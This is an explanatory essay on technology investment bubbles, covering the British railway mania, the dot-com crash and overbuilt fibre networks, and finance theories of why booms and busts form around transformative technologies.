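Railway building slowed sharply after the mania. Companies opened 1,400 miles of line in 1848 but averaged about 380 a year in the 1850s. Even that was nearly twice the rate of 1843 to 1845, before the lines of the mania opened. Investors returned in the 1860s to fund another boom, which added about as much mileage as the one of the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

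These figures have limits as evidence. Some of the railways' growth came from the strong growth of the British economy after 1850. Mileage and revenue also measure how much people used trains, not how fast the trains were improving. And finished track carries trains for decades, much longer than anyone expects an AI chip to stay useful. But an observer in 1849 who took the fall in railway shares as a sign that railways had reached their limit would have been wrong, because their business doubled in the next ten years.

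### Which promises failed

Promoters of the lines that Parliament authorised in 1845 forecast construction costs of £40.9 million, yearly revenue of £4.67 million and yearly profit of £2.85 million, a return of 7%. Odlyzko estimates that the lines built during the mania cost about 50% more to build than forecast, their revenue was 30 to 40% lower, and their operating costs were about half of revenue instead of the forecast 40%.

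Together these errors could reduce a forecast return of 7% to 2.5%. For every £100 of planned construction, promoters had forecast £11.40 of revenue and £7 of profit. If the same line cost £150, took in £7.40 and spent half of that on running trains, it made £3.70. In Campbell's data, which cover the older and better lines, the average dividend fell from 7.3% of shareholders' paid-in money in July 1847 to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

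Some companies had also exaggerated their profits. The best-known offender was George Hudson, the "Railway King", who controlled Brontë's line and others. But according to Campbell, inquiries into companies outside his control found few serious problems. The evidence against Hudson also emerged almost four years after prices peaked.

Falling revenue per mile did more lasting damage. The first railways had taken the busiest routes, so the new ones served quieter places or competed with existing lines. Campbell reports that between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest companies increased their receipts by 44% and their mileage by 110%. Shareholders of the York and North Midland set up a committee to find out where their money had gone. Although the company ran its whole network with the same technology, the committee found that the parts authorised before the mania were earning at least 7% a year,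 while those authorised in 1846 earned less than 0.1%.

The promises about how railways would benefit their users proved much more accurate. Journeys took less time, and Campbell cites research by the economic historian Tim Leunig on what the time saved was worth to the economy, though little of that value reached shareholders. Travel also became cheaper than promoters had assumed. They had usually expected fares of two pence a mile, and cuts below that benefited passengers but left the company worse off unless they attracted enough extra traffic.

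The railways spread further than sceptics had thought possible. In 1845 the Scottish writer William Aytoun published a satire about swindlers who promote an absurd Highland railway. Readers connected it with a real plan for a line through the valley of Strathfillan. In 1894 The Times noted that two railways ran through that valley.

Enthusiasts were most wrong about timing. Odlyzko estimates that they expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, with yearly revenue of up to £60 million. The network did not reach about 24,000 miles until the early 1920s, though revenue had passed £109 million by 1905. James Morrison, a member of Parliament who wanted lower fares, made a better forecast in 1846, when he wrote that within 20 or 30 years railways might earn £28 million a year, or 5% on £560 million of capital. Their capital reached that level in 1872 and their yearly profit did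 so in 1875. At a discount rate of 5%, a profit that arrives 25 years late is worth less than a third of the same profit on time.

### Could investors have known?

Historians disagree about whether investors could have foreseen this. Odlyzko thinks anyone with a newspaper and ordinary arithmetic could have done so by the middle of 1846.

His argument starts with the more than £200 million that investors had spent on railways or committed to them by August 1846. Many hoped for a return of 10% a year, which meant £20 million in annual profit. Even if running costs took only a third of revenue, the railways would need to collect £30 million a year by about 1850, five times their 1845 revenue, but they collected £12.7 million.

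Nobody surveyed investors, so Odlyzko infers the 10% figure from advertisements, speeches and shareholders' reactions to bad news. In August 1846 George Carr Glyn, chairman of the London and North-Western Railway, told a meeting that in his personal opinion the company could not maintain its 10% dividend. Some shareholders left at once for the stock exchange, and the shares fell by about 5% in two days.

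Odlyzko also believes that investors had a way to estimate demand. Specialists called traffic takers counted the stage-coach passengers along a proposed route, doubled the number to allow for the extra travellers a railway would attract, and multiplied by the expected fare. This method had predicted the 1845 revenue of the 1830s lines remarkably well, partly because its errors cancelled out. There were more passengers than expected, but they made shorter trips and paid less.

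Odlyzko applies the same method to the whole country. Coach licences, which the government taxed, imply about 358 million passenger-miles of coach travel in 1834. Doubling that figure and charging two pence a mile gives about £6 million of passenger revenue. Goods traffic in its usual proportion would add £3 million, for a total of £9 million. The traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines implied a total of at least £24 million. The most likely explanation is that the forecasts for rival lines counted the same passengers.

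This calculation is less decisive than Odlyzko suggests. The railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, 60% more than his £9 million ceiling, with far less track than he had allowed for. He concedes this and attributes the difference to economic growth, which the method ignored. An investor who trusted the £9 million figure would also have been badly wrong, though underestimating revenue was safer than overestimating it.

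A simpler warning from the time is better evidence. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner pointed out in the Edinburgh Review that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year from the public just to earn 5%, but investors carried on. The Times and The Economist had also attacked the mania, but they questioned whether the country could afford to build the lines, and hardly anyone asked who would ride on them.

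Campbell defends the investors by comparing dividend-paying railways with the 22 largest companies in other industries, such as banks, canals and docks. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he tested whether railway shares were unusually expensive for the dividends they paid, after allowing for differences in risk and company size. They were too expensive in 80 weeks when he made no allowance for growth, and in none when he allowed for how much each company's dividends actually grew over the next two years. When he used six years of growth, which included the collapse of dividends, they were too expensive in 41 weeks.

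He concludes that investors were short-sighted but rational. They foresaw the next two years well and priced railways consistently with other shares, but did not foresee the scale of railway building, the failed harvests or the crisis of 1847. An earlier version of his study, *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, went further, finding no significant difference in pricing in any week and concluding that there had been no bubble.

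The later, more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, but it is a weaker defence of investors than it seems. At a discount rate of 4%, the first two years of a steady dividend make up only 7.5% of a share's fundamental value. A buyer who forecast those two years perfectly could still overpay enormously by assuming that the prosperity would last. Campbell's main test also leaves out the new lines, which paid no dividends during the boom. He shows that they were cheaper than established lines relative to the capital invested in them, but they could still have been overpriced.

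In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* (2010), Campbell and his colleague John Turner built a daily share index that included the new companies. They found little support for the idea that prices fell because the spread of railways made investors demand higher returns, a theory that Pástor and Veronesi had applied to American railways. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012), they dispute the popular view of the mania as a trap for amateurs. If experienced people made the same mistake, the losses are harder to blame on ignorance. That doesn't undermine Odlyzko's argument, since he counts well-informed men such as Darwin and Mill among the deluded.

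Three kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute. Letters or brokers' records might show what dividends investors in 1845 expected for 1850. Historians could also compare each new line's share price with its traffic forecast, and check whether shares fell when news arrived or long afterwards. The evidence on timing is mixed. Shares fell in autumn 1845 when the blight, higher interest rates and the flood of new schemes arrived, as they should have if Campbell is right. But Parliament had finished approving the largest batch of lines by August 1846, and Lardner published his sum that October, yet the long decline began only in January 1847. It lasted about three years, and some of it reflected new shocks. The excess of track was public knowledge before the decline began, which favours Odlyzko for the later part of the mania, while Campbell better explains why shares in established railways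 rose.

Odlyzko calls the mania a collective hallucination, but he also describes railways as a revolutionary innovation that met an urgent need.

### American railway shares since 1900

The longest record of railway shares is American and begins in 1900, decades after the mania. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that railways fell from 63% of the value of the American stock market in 1900 to less than 1% today. Yet over that period their shares returned more than the American market as a whole, and more than the shares of newer technologies that competed with them.

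This is possible because the railways' share of the stock market shrinks when companies in new industries join it, but railway shareholders lose nothing when that happens. Their return depends on the price they paid. The growing-perpetuity formula gives a yearly return of P/V + g, where P is next year's profit, V is the price and g is the yearly growth in profit. A railway that costs ten times its yearly profit and never grows returns 10% a year. A company in a newer industry that costs 40 times its profit and grows by 6% a year returns 8.5%.

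The American record starts when railways already dominated the market, so it leaves out any losses early investors had suffered by then. It therefore does not show that the people who financed the first railways did well. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026) quotes the Yearbook's advice that "investors should shun neither new nor old industries", because people sometimes overpay for a young industry or give up on an old one too soon.

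## What happened to the internet after the crash of 2000?

American technology shares lost about three quarters of their value between March 2000 and September 2002, while traffic on American internet networks doubled each year. A false claim about how fast that traffic was growing contributed to the losses by leading telecoms companies to lay far more cable than they needed.

### From Netscape to the bottom

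Historians often date the boom from 9 August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, first sold shares to the public. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where many young technology companies list, closed at 1,005 that day. Many first-time investors bought shares as it rose to a peak of 5,132 on 10 March 2000. By 23 September 2002 it had fallen to 1,185. Goldfarb and Kirsch put the loss at $4.4 trillion. Internet companies fell faster. An index of 400 of them rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. Adjusted for inflation, the Nasdaq did not regain its peak until January 2018.

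In September 2002, the index was 18% higher than on the day Netscape went public. American internet traffic grew nearly 7,000-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2002.

### eToys

The toy shop eToys opened its website in October 1997 and went public in May 1999 at $20 a share. The price was about $76.50 by the end of the first day, making the company worth more than Toys "R" Us, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Etoys Inc*. Goldfarb and Kirsch date the $86 share price to February 2000, but InternetNews' *Adieu, eToys* gives 11 October 1999. The earlier date is much more likely, because the shares ended 1999 at $26.25 and had dropped to about $17 by the end of January. They had therefore fallen 80% from $86 before the Nasdaq peaked.

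Customers liked eToys. Its sales rose from $30 million in the year to March 1999 to $151 million in the year to March 2000, and its customer accounts rose from 365,000 to 1.9 million, according to E-Commerce Times' *eToys at the Crossroads*. (Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the earlier year's $30 million with a single day's sales at Toys "R" Us.) But eToys lost $148 million in the later year, or 98 cents for every dollar of sales.

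eToys, the best-known online toy shop, was relying on Christmas 2000 to survive, and expected to sell $210 million to $240 million of toys. It sold $131.2 million in the last quarter of the year, 23% more than a year before, according to InternetNews' *eToys On the Ropes*. Its rival Toysrus.com, which had teamed up with Amazon, sold $124 million online in the nine weeks before Christmas, an increase of 218%, according to E-Commerce Times' *Embattled eToys Slashes 700 Jobs*. Together the two shops sold about 75% more than in the previous holiday season, so people were buying many more toys online even as eToys ran out of money.

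In February 2001 eToys warned investors that its shares were "worthless", CNN Money (2001) reported, and in March it shut down. KB, a chain of physical toy shops, bought the website for about $3.35 million and reopened it later that year. InternetNews blamed the failure on price competition, how easily large retailers could enter the market, and customers with no loyalty to the brand. All three limited how much eToys could keep of the value it created. InternetNews thought the website itself was far better than many of its competitors' sites.

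### Which curves slowed

The table shows the Nasdaq's level at the end of each year and three measures of internet use in the United States. The traffic estimates cover the main long-distance links, or backbones, in December of each year, in terabytes (trillions of bytes) a month. They come from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, as reproduced in *Internet traffic*. The online share of retail sales is for the last quarter of each year and comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, counted the broadband lines. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

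| Year | Nasdaq Composite | Backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Online share of retail sales | Broadband lines (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2,193 | 5,000–8,000 | – | – |
| 1999 | 4,069 | 10,000–16,000 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 2000 | 2,471 | 20,000–35,000 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 2001 | 1,950 | 40,000–70,000 | 1.2% | 13 |
| 2002 | 1,336 | 80,000–140,000 | 1.5% | 20 |
| 2003 | 2,003 | – | 1.9% | 28 |
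| 2004 | 2,175 | – | 2.2% | 38 |
| 2005 | 2,205 | – | 2.6% | 50 |
| 2006 | 2,415 | 450,000–800,000 | 3.1% | – |

Internet traffic doubled in 2001 and again in 2002, the two worst full years for technology companies, and the number of broadband lines nearly tripled. The number of internet users worldwide rose from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

Traffic growth eventually slowed. The midpoint of the estimated range rose by about 54% a year between 2002 and 2006, and by little more than 30% in 2011. Estimates are missing for some years, so it is hard to say when growth slowed, but Caslon's *Metrics guide* cites figures from the research firm TeleGeography that suggest it happened well after the crash. Traffic across national borders grew by 103% in 2004 and by 49% in 2005.

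Growth in American online sales slowed during the crash, but sales did not fall in any quarter. They rose by 72% between the last quarters of 1999 and 2000, by only 11% in the year to the third quarter of 2001, and by 38% the following year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*. The slowdown may have had little to do with share prices, since the United States was in recession for most of 2001 and the terrorist attacks of 11 September happened in the weakest quarter.

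Amazon's growth slowed too. Sales of its books, music and video group grew by 30% in 2000, down from 122% in 1999, according to Publishers Weekly's *Bezos Stays Upbeat Despite Brutal Year* (2001), though its international revenue more than doubled. Its shares fell by more than 90% from their peak.

As with the railways, the enthusiasts were most wrong about timing. Toby Lenk, who ran eToys, believed that traditional retailers would soon disappear. Six years after his company closed, Americans still did about 97% of their shopping offline, and in early 2026 the share was 83%.

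### Doubling every 100 days

Investors in eToys misjudged how much profit an online shop could make. Many investors in telecoms companies relied on an incorrect figure.

In 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Words Matter*, a 2003 post on the TaoSecurity blog, traces the report's footnote to a single telephone interview in December 1997 with a man at the market research firm J.D. Power. Most people blamed the claim on the telecoms company WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran the largest internet backbone. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer was still saying that usage had doubled every three months for five years.

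Others with more authority repeated the claim. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, who wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. If Crowe had been right, Level 3 could have charged high prices while the shortage lasted.

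The claim had once been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached the general public. But in *The size and growth rate of the internet*, published in October 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratories estimated that growth had already fallen back to about 100% a year. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, had given the same figure for the backbone of his employer, MCI, in a November 1997 email preserved on a Columbia University page. In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic had continued to roughly double each year through 2000, though they lacked comprehensive data and allowed for annual growth of anywhere between 70% and 150%.

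Small differences in the time it takes traffic to double have large effects. A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^3.65, or 12.6, in a year. After three years the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost 250:

| Years | Growth if traffic doubles yearly | Growth if it doubles every 100 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12.6 times | 6 |
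| 2 | 4 times | 158 times | 39 |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,978 times | 247 |

Suppose a company with a full network expanded it to meet three years of growth at the faster rate. If traffic instead doubled yearly, the company would be using 0.4% of the new network after three years, and filling it would take 11 years in total.

Anyone could have used public figures to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At the end of 1994, the main American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if this traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, it would have reached about 250 million terabytes a month. That is about 5 million bits a second, day and night, for each of 150 million American users. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

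Many engineers knew that internet traffic was growing more slowly than claimed. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network operators what they had believed at the time. By his summary, newcomers had tended to take the claim seriously, especially at small companies whose own traffic was exploding. Veterans at large companies were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but kept quiet in public. Some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim also helped them win budgets for new equipment. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko had to explain to managers of AT&T's own internet service that internet traffic was doubling each year, because they had been telling customers that it grew tenfold. Many people in the room looked disappointed, which surprised him, because AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold and the correction meant that the company was gaining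 market share.

These recollections are from ten years later, and people may prefer to remember that they were not fooled. But the 1998 paper and Cerf's email confirm that the right figure was available well before the peak.

### How the fibre came to lie unused

Telecoms companies built networks for the growth they had heard about. Odlyzko's December 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, compared supply and demand on America's long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The length of fibre grew fivefold. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data, which multiplied a fibre's capacity by about 100. Together these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

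Demand rose so little because the internet was a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used about 10% of the bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45% and grew by 10% a year, and companies' private data lines used the other 45% and grew by 40% a year. With internet traffic doubling yearly, total demand after four years was

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0 times its starting level.

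Odlyzko identifies two errors in the business plans. Companies believed an absurd growth rate for the internet and then applied that rate to the whole network.

The first error alone could have justified the construction. If internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, it would have grown almost 25,000-fold in four years and raised total demand nearly 2,500-fold, so even 500 times the capacity would have been too little.

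Technical progress accounts for most of the excess capacity. Without the hundredfold increase in what a fibre could carry, the fivefold increase in fibre would have roughly matched the fourfold increase in demand. The telecoms crash happened partly because the technology improved faster than its owners could use it, not because of a lack of progress.

By 2002 a single fibre with the best equipment could carry 800 billion bits a second, while all the internet traffic on American backbones averaged about 300 billion. Companies left much of the fibre "dark", without the lasers and electronics needed to send data through it.

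Low use of the working lines is weaker evidence of waste than the dark fibre, because working networks usually have spare capacity. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate that traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the capacity in service. But Odlyzko (2003) found in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* that internet backbones normally run at 10% to 15% of capacity, partly because carriers have to add capacity in large steps and demand grows quickly.

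*MINTS* (2009), the home page of the Minnesota traffic studies, puts the money wasted in the United States at well over $100 billion. Some of it belonged to investors in companies that had forecast demand correctly. Odlyzko later pointed out that Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, had assumed that traffic would double each year. But it had not expected so many rivals, who entered the business because they believed traffic would grow far faster. Global Crossing also expanded into cables on land, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom filed that July, after the discovery of a huge accounting fraud.

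Growing traffic could not save such companies, because even heavy traffic brought in little money. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American mobile phones generated about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, a small fraction of what the internet carried. Yet mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion that year, while internet access in America brought in less than $25 billion. Two years later, at the prices carriers then charged one another, moving all the traffic on America's backbones cost only about $2 billion a year. The shareholders and lenders who had paid for the networks lost money, while customers could use the capacity cheaply.

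Internet traffic kept growing quickly after the crash, even though the claim that it doubled every 100 days was false. In the abstract of *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003), Odlyzko wrote that the growth rates behind the bubble were myths, but that traffic was still close to doubling each year. He had described that pace as much faster than in any other communications service.

Odlyzko and Coffman were themselves too optimistic about traffic growth. In 2001 they saw reasonable arguments for expecting traffic to double every year for the rest of the decade. That would have meant a thousandfold increase between 2000 and 2010, but traffic grew about a hundredfold.

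### "Net is passing fad"

As dot-coms failed, some observers decided that the public was losing interest in the internet itself. The best-known case began with Virtual Society?, a British research programme of 22 projects on how people used new technology. Its director, the sociologist Steve Woolgar, was cautious at first. In an article of 23 June, *Where is the paperless office?*, Woolgar (2000) wrote that the rapid expansion of internet use "may not continue" because many teenagers had stopped using it, but that overall use was still growing and the teenagers might return with better mobile phones.

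In December, a blunter report from the programme suggested that the internet might in some ways be a fad, and put the number of former users at up to 2 million in Britain and 28 million in the United States. "Wholesale take up of the net is clearly not happening," Woolgar said, as quoted in The Media Leader's *E-revolution Proving Slow To Materialise, Says Report*. The technology site The Register ran the headline "Net is passing fad".

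Research on former internet users began before the crash. Sally Wyatt, one of the programme's researchers, had prepared her paper, *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach*, for a conference in October 1999, five months before the Nasdaq peaked. *Why have some people stopped using the Internet?* (Blank, 2013) reports that 3% of British people were former users in 2013, which is between 1.5 and 2 million people, about as many as in 2000. It was a mistake to treat them as the start of an exodus, because British internet use rose from 59% of people aged 14 and over in 2003 to 78% in 2013, according to domain-b's *Brits getting bored with internet* (2013).

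Figures from the time also suggested that the internet was not a fad. In the month of the "fad" headlines, 11.5 million Britons were online at home, and users were going online about four more times a month than a year earlier, according to InternetNews' *11.5 Million Brits Now Online at Home*. Growth did pause for a few months in 2001. In *UK Internet Trends*, Enders Analysis reported that 15 million British adults regularly went online at home in both the second and third quarters. It attributed the pause to the season and expected growth to resume.

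A second prediction from 2000, that many Britons would stay offline, was partly right. Ipsos' *Can't Surf, Won't Surf* (2000) reported the pollster MORI's finding that 15 million British adults said they would not go online, mostly because they saw no use for it. Many of them may have meant it, since more than a fifth of Britons aged 14 and over were still offline thirteen years later. The internet kept spreading, though their refusal limited how far.

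Business leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001 went further and pronounced the internet revolution "over", according to a Guardian report quoted in Heise's *Everything Old is New Again*. The mood there had been euphoric a year earlier. Internet use had grown strongly in between, and the obvious change was that the price of internet shares had fallen. Over the next five years, the number of internet users worldwide more than doubled.

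Even while prices were falling, some people treated the value of internet shares and the usefulness of the internet as separate questions. On 3 August 2000, Hamish McRae, a columnist for The Independent, wrote about a bad week in which one dot-com planned to close and a bank had to suspend its online service. *Don't be fooled* nonetheless argued that the internet revolution had only just begun, and that separate "internet businesses" would disappear because every business would become one.

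### Technology shares bought at the peak

Despite the crash, technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the 29 years to the end of 2025, against 10.0% for the American market as a whole, according to the Yearbook by Dimson and colleagues. At those rates, $1 would have grown to about $46 in technology and $16 in the market. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, even people who bought the technology sector at its peak in March 2000 would still be ahead of the market.

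This gives some support to Fama's argument about the two Microsofts. A few enormous successes can make up for hundreds of failures. But the result applies to an investor who owned the whole sector and held it through a fall of more than three quarters. Someone who put everything into eToys had no later gains to offset the loss.

The technology sector's return above the market's since March 2000 does not prove that its prices then were fair. Investors could not have known which later inventions would lift the sector, and they could have bought the same companies for a fraction of the price two years later. The comparison also ends in December 2025, after enthusiasm for AI had pushed up technology shares for three years. If those shares turn out to have been overpriced too, part of the apparent success of the March 2000 buyers will have come from a second bubble.

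## Why does finance theory expect bubbles around technologies that matter?

Railways and the internet both transformed the economy, and many of the people who invested in them lost money. Economists differ on why. Some think rational investors could produce this pattern without making a mistake, while others think optimists outbid everyone else, or that a crash is part of how societies adopt every great technology. Which explanation is right affects what we can infer about a technology when its makers' shares collapse.

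### Learning and risk

The theory that Campbell and Turner tested on British railways comes from *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009). In the model, an "old economy" holds almost all of a country's capital and uses familiar technology. Then someone invents a new technology, and a few small companies, the "new economy", start to use it. At first, investors think that switching the whole economy to the new technology is equally likely to make production more or less efficient. Switching costs 10% of the capital converted and can't be undone, so doing it immediately would be reckless. But a small trial is free, and investors can learn from it.

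Investors learn by watching how productive the new companies are. Good results raise their estimate of the gain from switching to the new technology, and each year of results makes the estimate more precise. After eight years they decide whether the whole economy should switch. Under the paper's main assumptions, they switch only if they expect a gain of at least 3.9 percentage points a year, in an economy whose capital earns about 12%. About 0.6 points of that gain cover the cost of converting, and the other 3.3 compensate investors for the risk that they have misjudged the technology.

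While few companies use the technology, a disappointment hurts only those companies. Economists call this firm-specific risk, and it adds little to the discount rate because investors can limit their losses by also owning shares in banks, farms and shops. But once the whole economy is likely to adopt the technology, a disappointment would make everyone poorer at the same time. Investors cannot avoid this economy-wide risk by owning a wider range of shares, so they apply a higher discount rate to the new companies' future cash.

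Good news about the technology thus has two opposite effects on share prices. It raises the profits that investors expect, and it raises the discount rate by making adoption more likely. The effect on profits is stronger at first, and the effect on the discount rate is stronger near the end. The growing-perpetuity formula can illustrate this with invented figures, if profits grow by 2% a year:

| Stage | Profit expected next year | Discount rate | Fundamental value |
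|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the invention | $1 billion | 6% | 1/(0.06 − 0.02) = $25 billion |
| Height of the boom | $2.5 billion | 7% | 2.5/(0.07 − 0.02) = $50 billion |
| Adoption almost certain | $3 billion | 12% | 3/(0.12 − 0.02) = $30 billion |

In the last step the companies lose 40% of their value even though investors expect 20% more profit. The price equals fundamental value throughout, so this is a boom and bust without a bubble.

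The model's own formula gives an even larger fall. At the moment of the decision, the new companies' value, relative to the capital they use, is proportional to

exp(Aψ + ½A²σ²) if the technology stays small, and

exp(Aψ + ½A²σ²(1 − 2γ)) if the whole economy adopts it.

Here ψ is the yearly gain in productivity that investors expect, σ measures how unsure they are about it, γ measures how much they dislike risk, and A increases with the time left to enjoy the gain. While the technology stays small, uncertainty makes the companies that use it more valuable, because with compound growth a pleasant surprise adds more than an equally large disappointment takes away. After adoption, uncertainty makes them less valuable. Under the paper's main assumptions, A is about 18, σ is about 3.5 percentage points and γ is 4. Suppose two technologies have almost the same expected gain, but one is just good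 enough to adopt and the other falls just short. The companies that use the adopted technology are then worth exp(−γA²σ²), or about 0.2, times as much as the companies that use the other one.

Nobody in the model expects this fall. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 technologies, of which the economy adopted about 2%. When a technology was adopted, the new companies' value rose and then fell, and the fall took five years on average. In the other cases, their value drifted downwards. Across all 50,000, investors earned the average return they had expected.

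Historians of technological revolutions look only at the 2%. Because they study technologies they know the economy adopted, they unintentionally select the cases in which good news arrived and risk then became economy-wide. This selection bias makes the boom and bust plain in hindsight, although an investor at the time could not have profited from it. That fits Fama's complaint that people identify bubbles only afterwards. The 2% follows from assumptions that Pástor and Veronesi chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real technologies succeed.

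### The tests on the internet and American railways

If Pástor and Veronesi are right, shares in the new companies should move more closely with the rest of the market as adoption approaches. Economists measure this with a number called beta. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise or fall by 2% when the rest of the market moves by 1%. Theories that explain bubbles by investors' overexcitement alone don't usually predict a change in beta.

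For the internet, Pástor and Veronesi compared the Nasdaq index with shares on the older American exchanges. The Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and the middle of 2002. Over the same period its volatility tripled, while volatility on the older exchanges doubled. Both groups of shares hit their low in October 2002, and American productivity growth then rose from about 1% a year to 2.5% by 2004. In the model, this pattern means investors had become certain by 2002 that the whole economy would adopt the internet.

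American railway shares followed a similar course before the Civil War. Their beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, then fell to about 1.0 after 1857. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares lost 58% of their value and other shares lost 34%. Yet the rail network grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and in 1856 a railway bridge crossed the Mississippi for the first time.

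The railway evidence is thin. Pástor and Veronesi could not calculate returns for more than five railway shares in any month before 1848, and their estimates of beta have wide margins of error. A banking panic, an embezzlement at a large trust company and the loss of a shipment of government gold at sea also occurred in 1857, and any of them could have lowered share prices. The tests are also partly circular, because the peak in beta and the bottom of the market help to set the date of adoption that the theory is then supposed to explain.

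Two studies that Pástor and Veronesi cite are less open to this objection. Bharath and Viswanathan studied 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. Those that launched before March 2000 took on more company-specific risk, while those that launched later became more exposed to economy-wide risk. Hoberg and Phillips examined industry booms from 1972 to 2004 and found the predicted changes in competitive industries, but not in those dominated by a few companies.

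Rising discount rates probably explain part of the internet crash, but not why eToys spent almost two dollars for every dollar of sales. The model also can't account for the unused fibre, because its investors put almost no money into the technology before they adopt it. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this, and accept that irrational investors may have contributed to both the overbuilding and the high prices. *Technological Growth and Asset Pricing* presents another model, in which companies have to invest before they can use a new technology, and share values still go through cycles as they do so.

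### When optimists set the price

Investors can also push a price above fundamental value when their average opinion is correct, as Edward Miller argued in 1977. According to *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981), he held that a share's price reflects only the expectations of the most optimistic minority.

The argument depends on how hard it is to bet against a share. Someone who expects the price to fall can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less before returning them. If nobody will lend the shares, or the fee is too high, pessimists can only stay out of the market, which leaves the trading to optimists.

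Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, give a formula for the result. Suppose that investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between μ − κ and μ + κ, and that they want a discount c for bearing the risk. If short selling is possible, the price is μ − c, however much they disagree. If it is impossible and κ is at least as large as c, the price is

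P = μ + κ − 2√(κc)

With an average estimate of $100 and a discount of $10, the prices are:

| Range of estimates | Price with short selling | Price without short selling | Investors who own the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 to $110 | $90 | $90 | All |
| $60 to $140 | $90 | $100 | Half |
| $10 to $190 | $90 | $130 | A third |

The last column shows a market without short selling. As disagreement grows, the share becomes more expensive, although the average estimate never changes. If that estimate is right, people who pay $130 for the share will lose $30 on average, even though the technology will have done what the average investor expected.

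Investors may even pay more than they think a share is worth because they hope to sell it to someone more optimistic. *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) gives an example. A share will pay $100 if two rounds of news are both good, $50 if only one is, and nothing if neither is. Investor A always thinks the chance of good news is 50%. Investor B agrees about the first round, but thinks the chance of good news in the second is 80% if the first was good and 20% if it was bad.

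At the start, both expect the share to pay $50. After good news, A would value it at $75 and B at $90, so B would buy it for $90. After bad news, A would value it at $25 and B at $10, so A would buy it for $25. Each therefore sees an equal chance of being able to sell it for $90 or $25, and is willing to pay the average, $57.50, today. The extra $7.50 is a bubble, even though the two agree at the start about what the share will pay.

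New technologies are likely to widen such disagreements because there is little experience to settle them. People are also too sure of their own opinions. In an experiment Xiong cites, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but only 60% of the ranges did. Financial advisers can add to the disagreement by praising a technology to avoid seeming old-fashioned, because some clients allow for this and others don't.

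The best evidence for the theory comes from Palm, a handheld computer maker owned by the network equipment company 3Com. In early 2000, 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public and said it would give the rest to its own shareholders. The price that investors paid for the 5% made 3Com's remaining Palm shares worth $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com. As with Thaler's Cuba fund, investors could see that a price was wrong without forecasting profits. But so few Palm shares were available that short sellers struggled to borrow them. Between March and July, short positions rose from less than 20% to 150% of the tradeable shares (people can lend the same share more than once), and the discrepancy disappeared.

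The supply of shares may also help explain why internet stock prices collapsed in 2000 with so little news, a question Ivo Welch raised. After a company goes public, its founders and early backers usually have to wait months before they can sell. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong show in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* that a price that depends on a few optimists should fall when this wait ends, because there are then many more shares for those optimists to buy. For many internet companies, the wait ended in early 2000.

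Broader statistical tests have produced conflicting results. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports that shares were overpriced when investors disagreed and short selling was difficult, but not when only one of these conditions held. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports that shares earned higher returns when analysts disagreed more about them, the opposite of what Miller predicted. The first paper is the fairer test because it examines both conditions together, and Miller's argument requires both.

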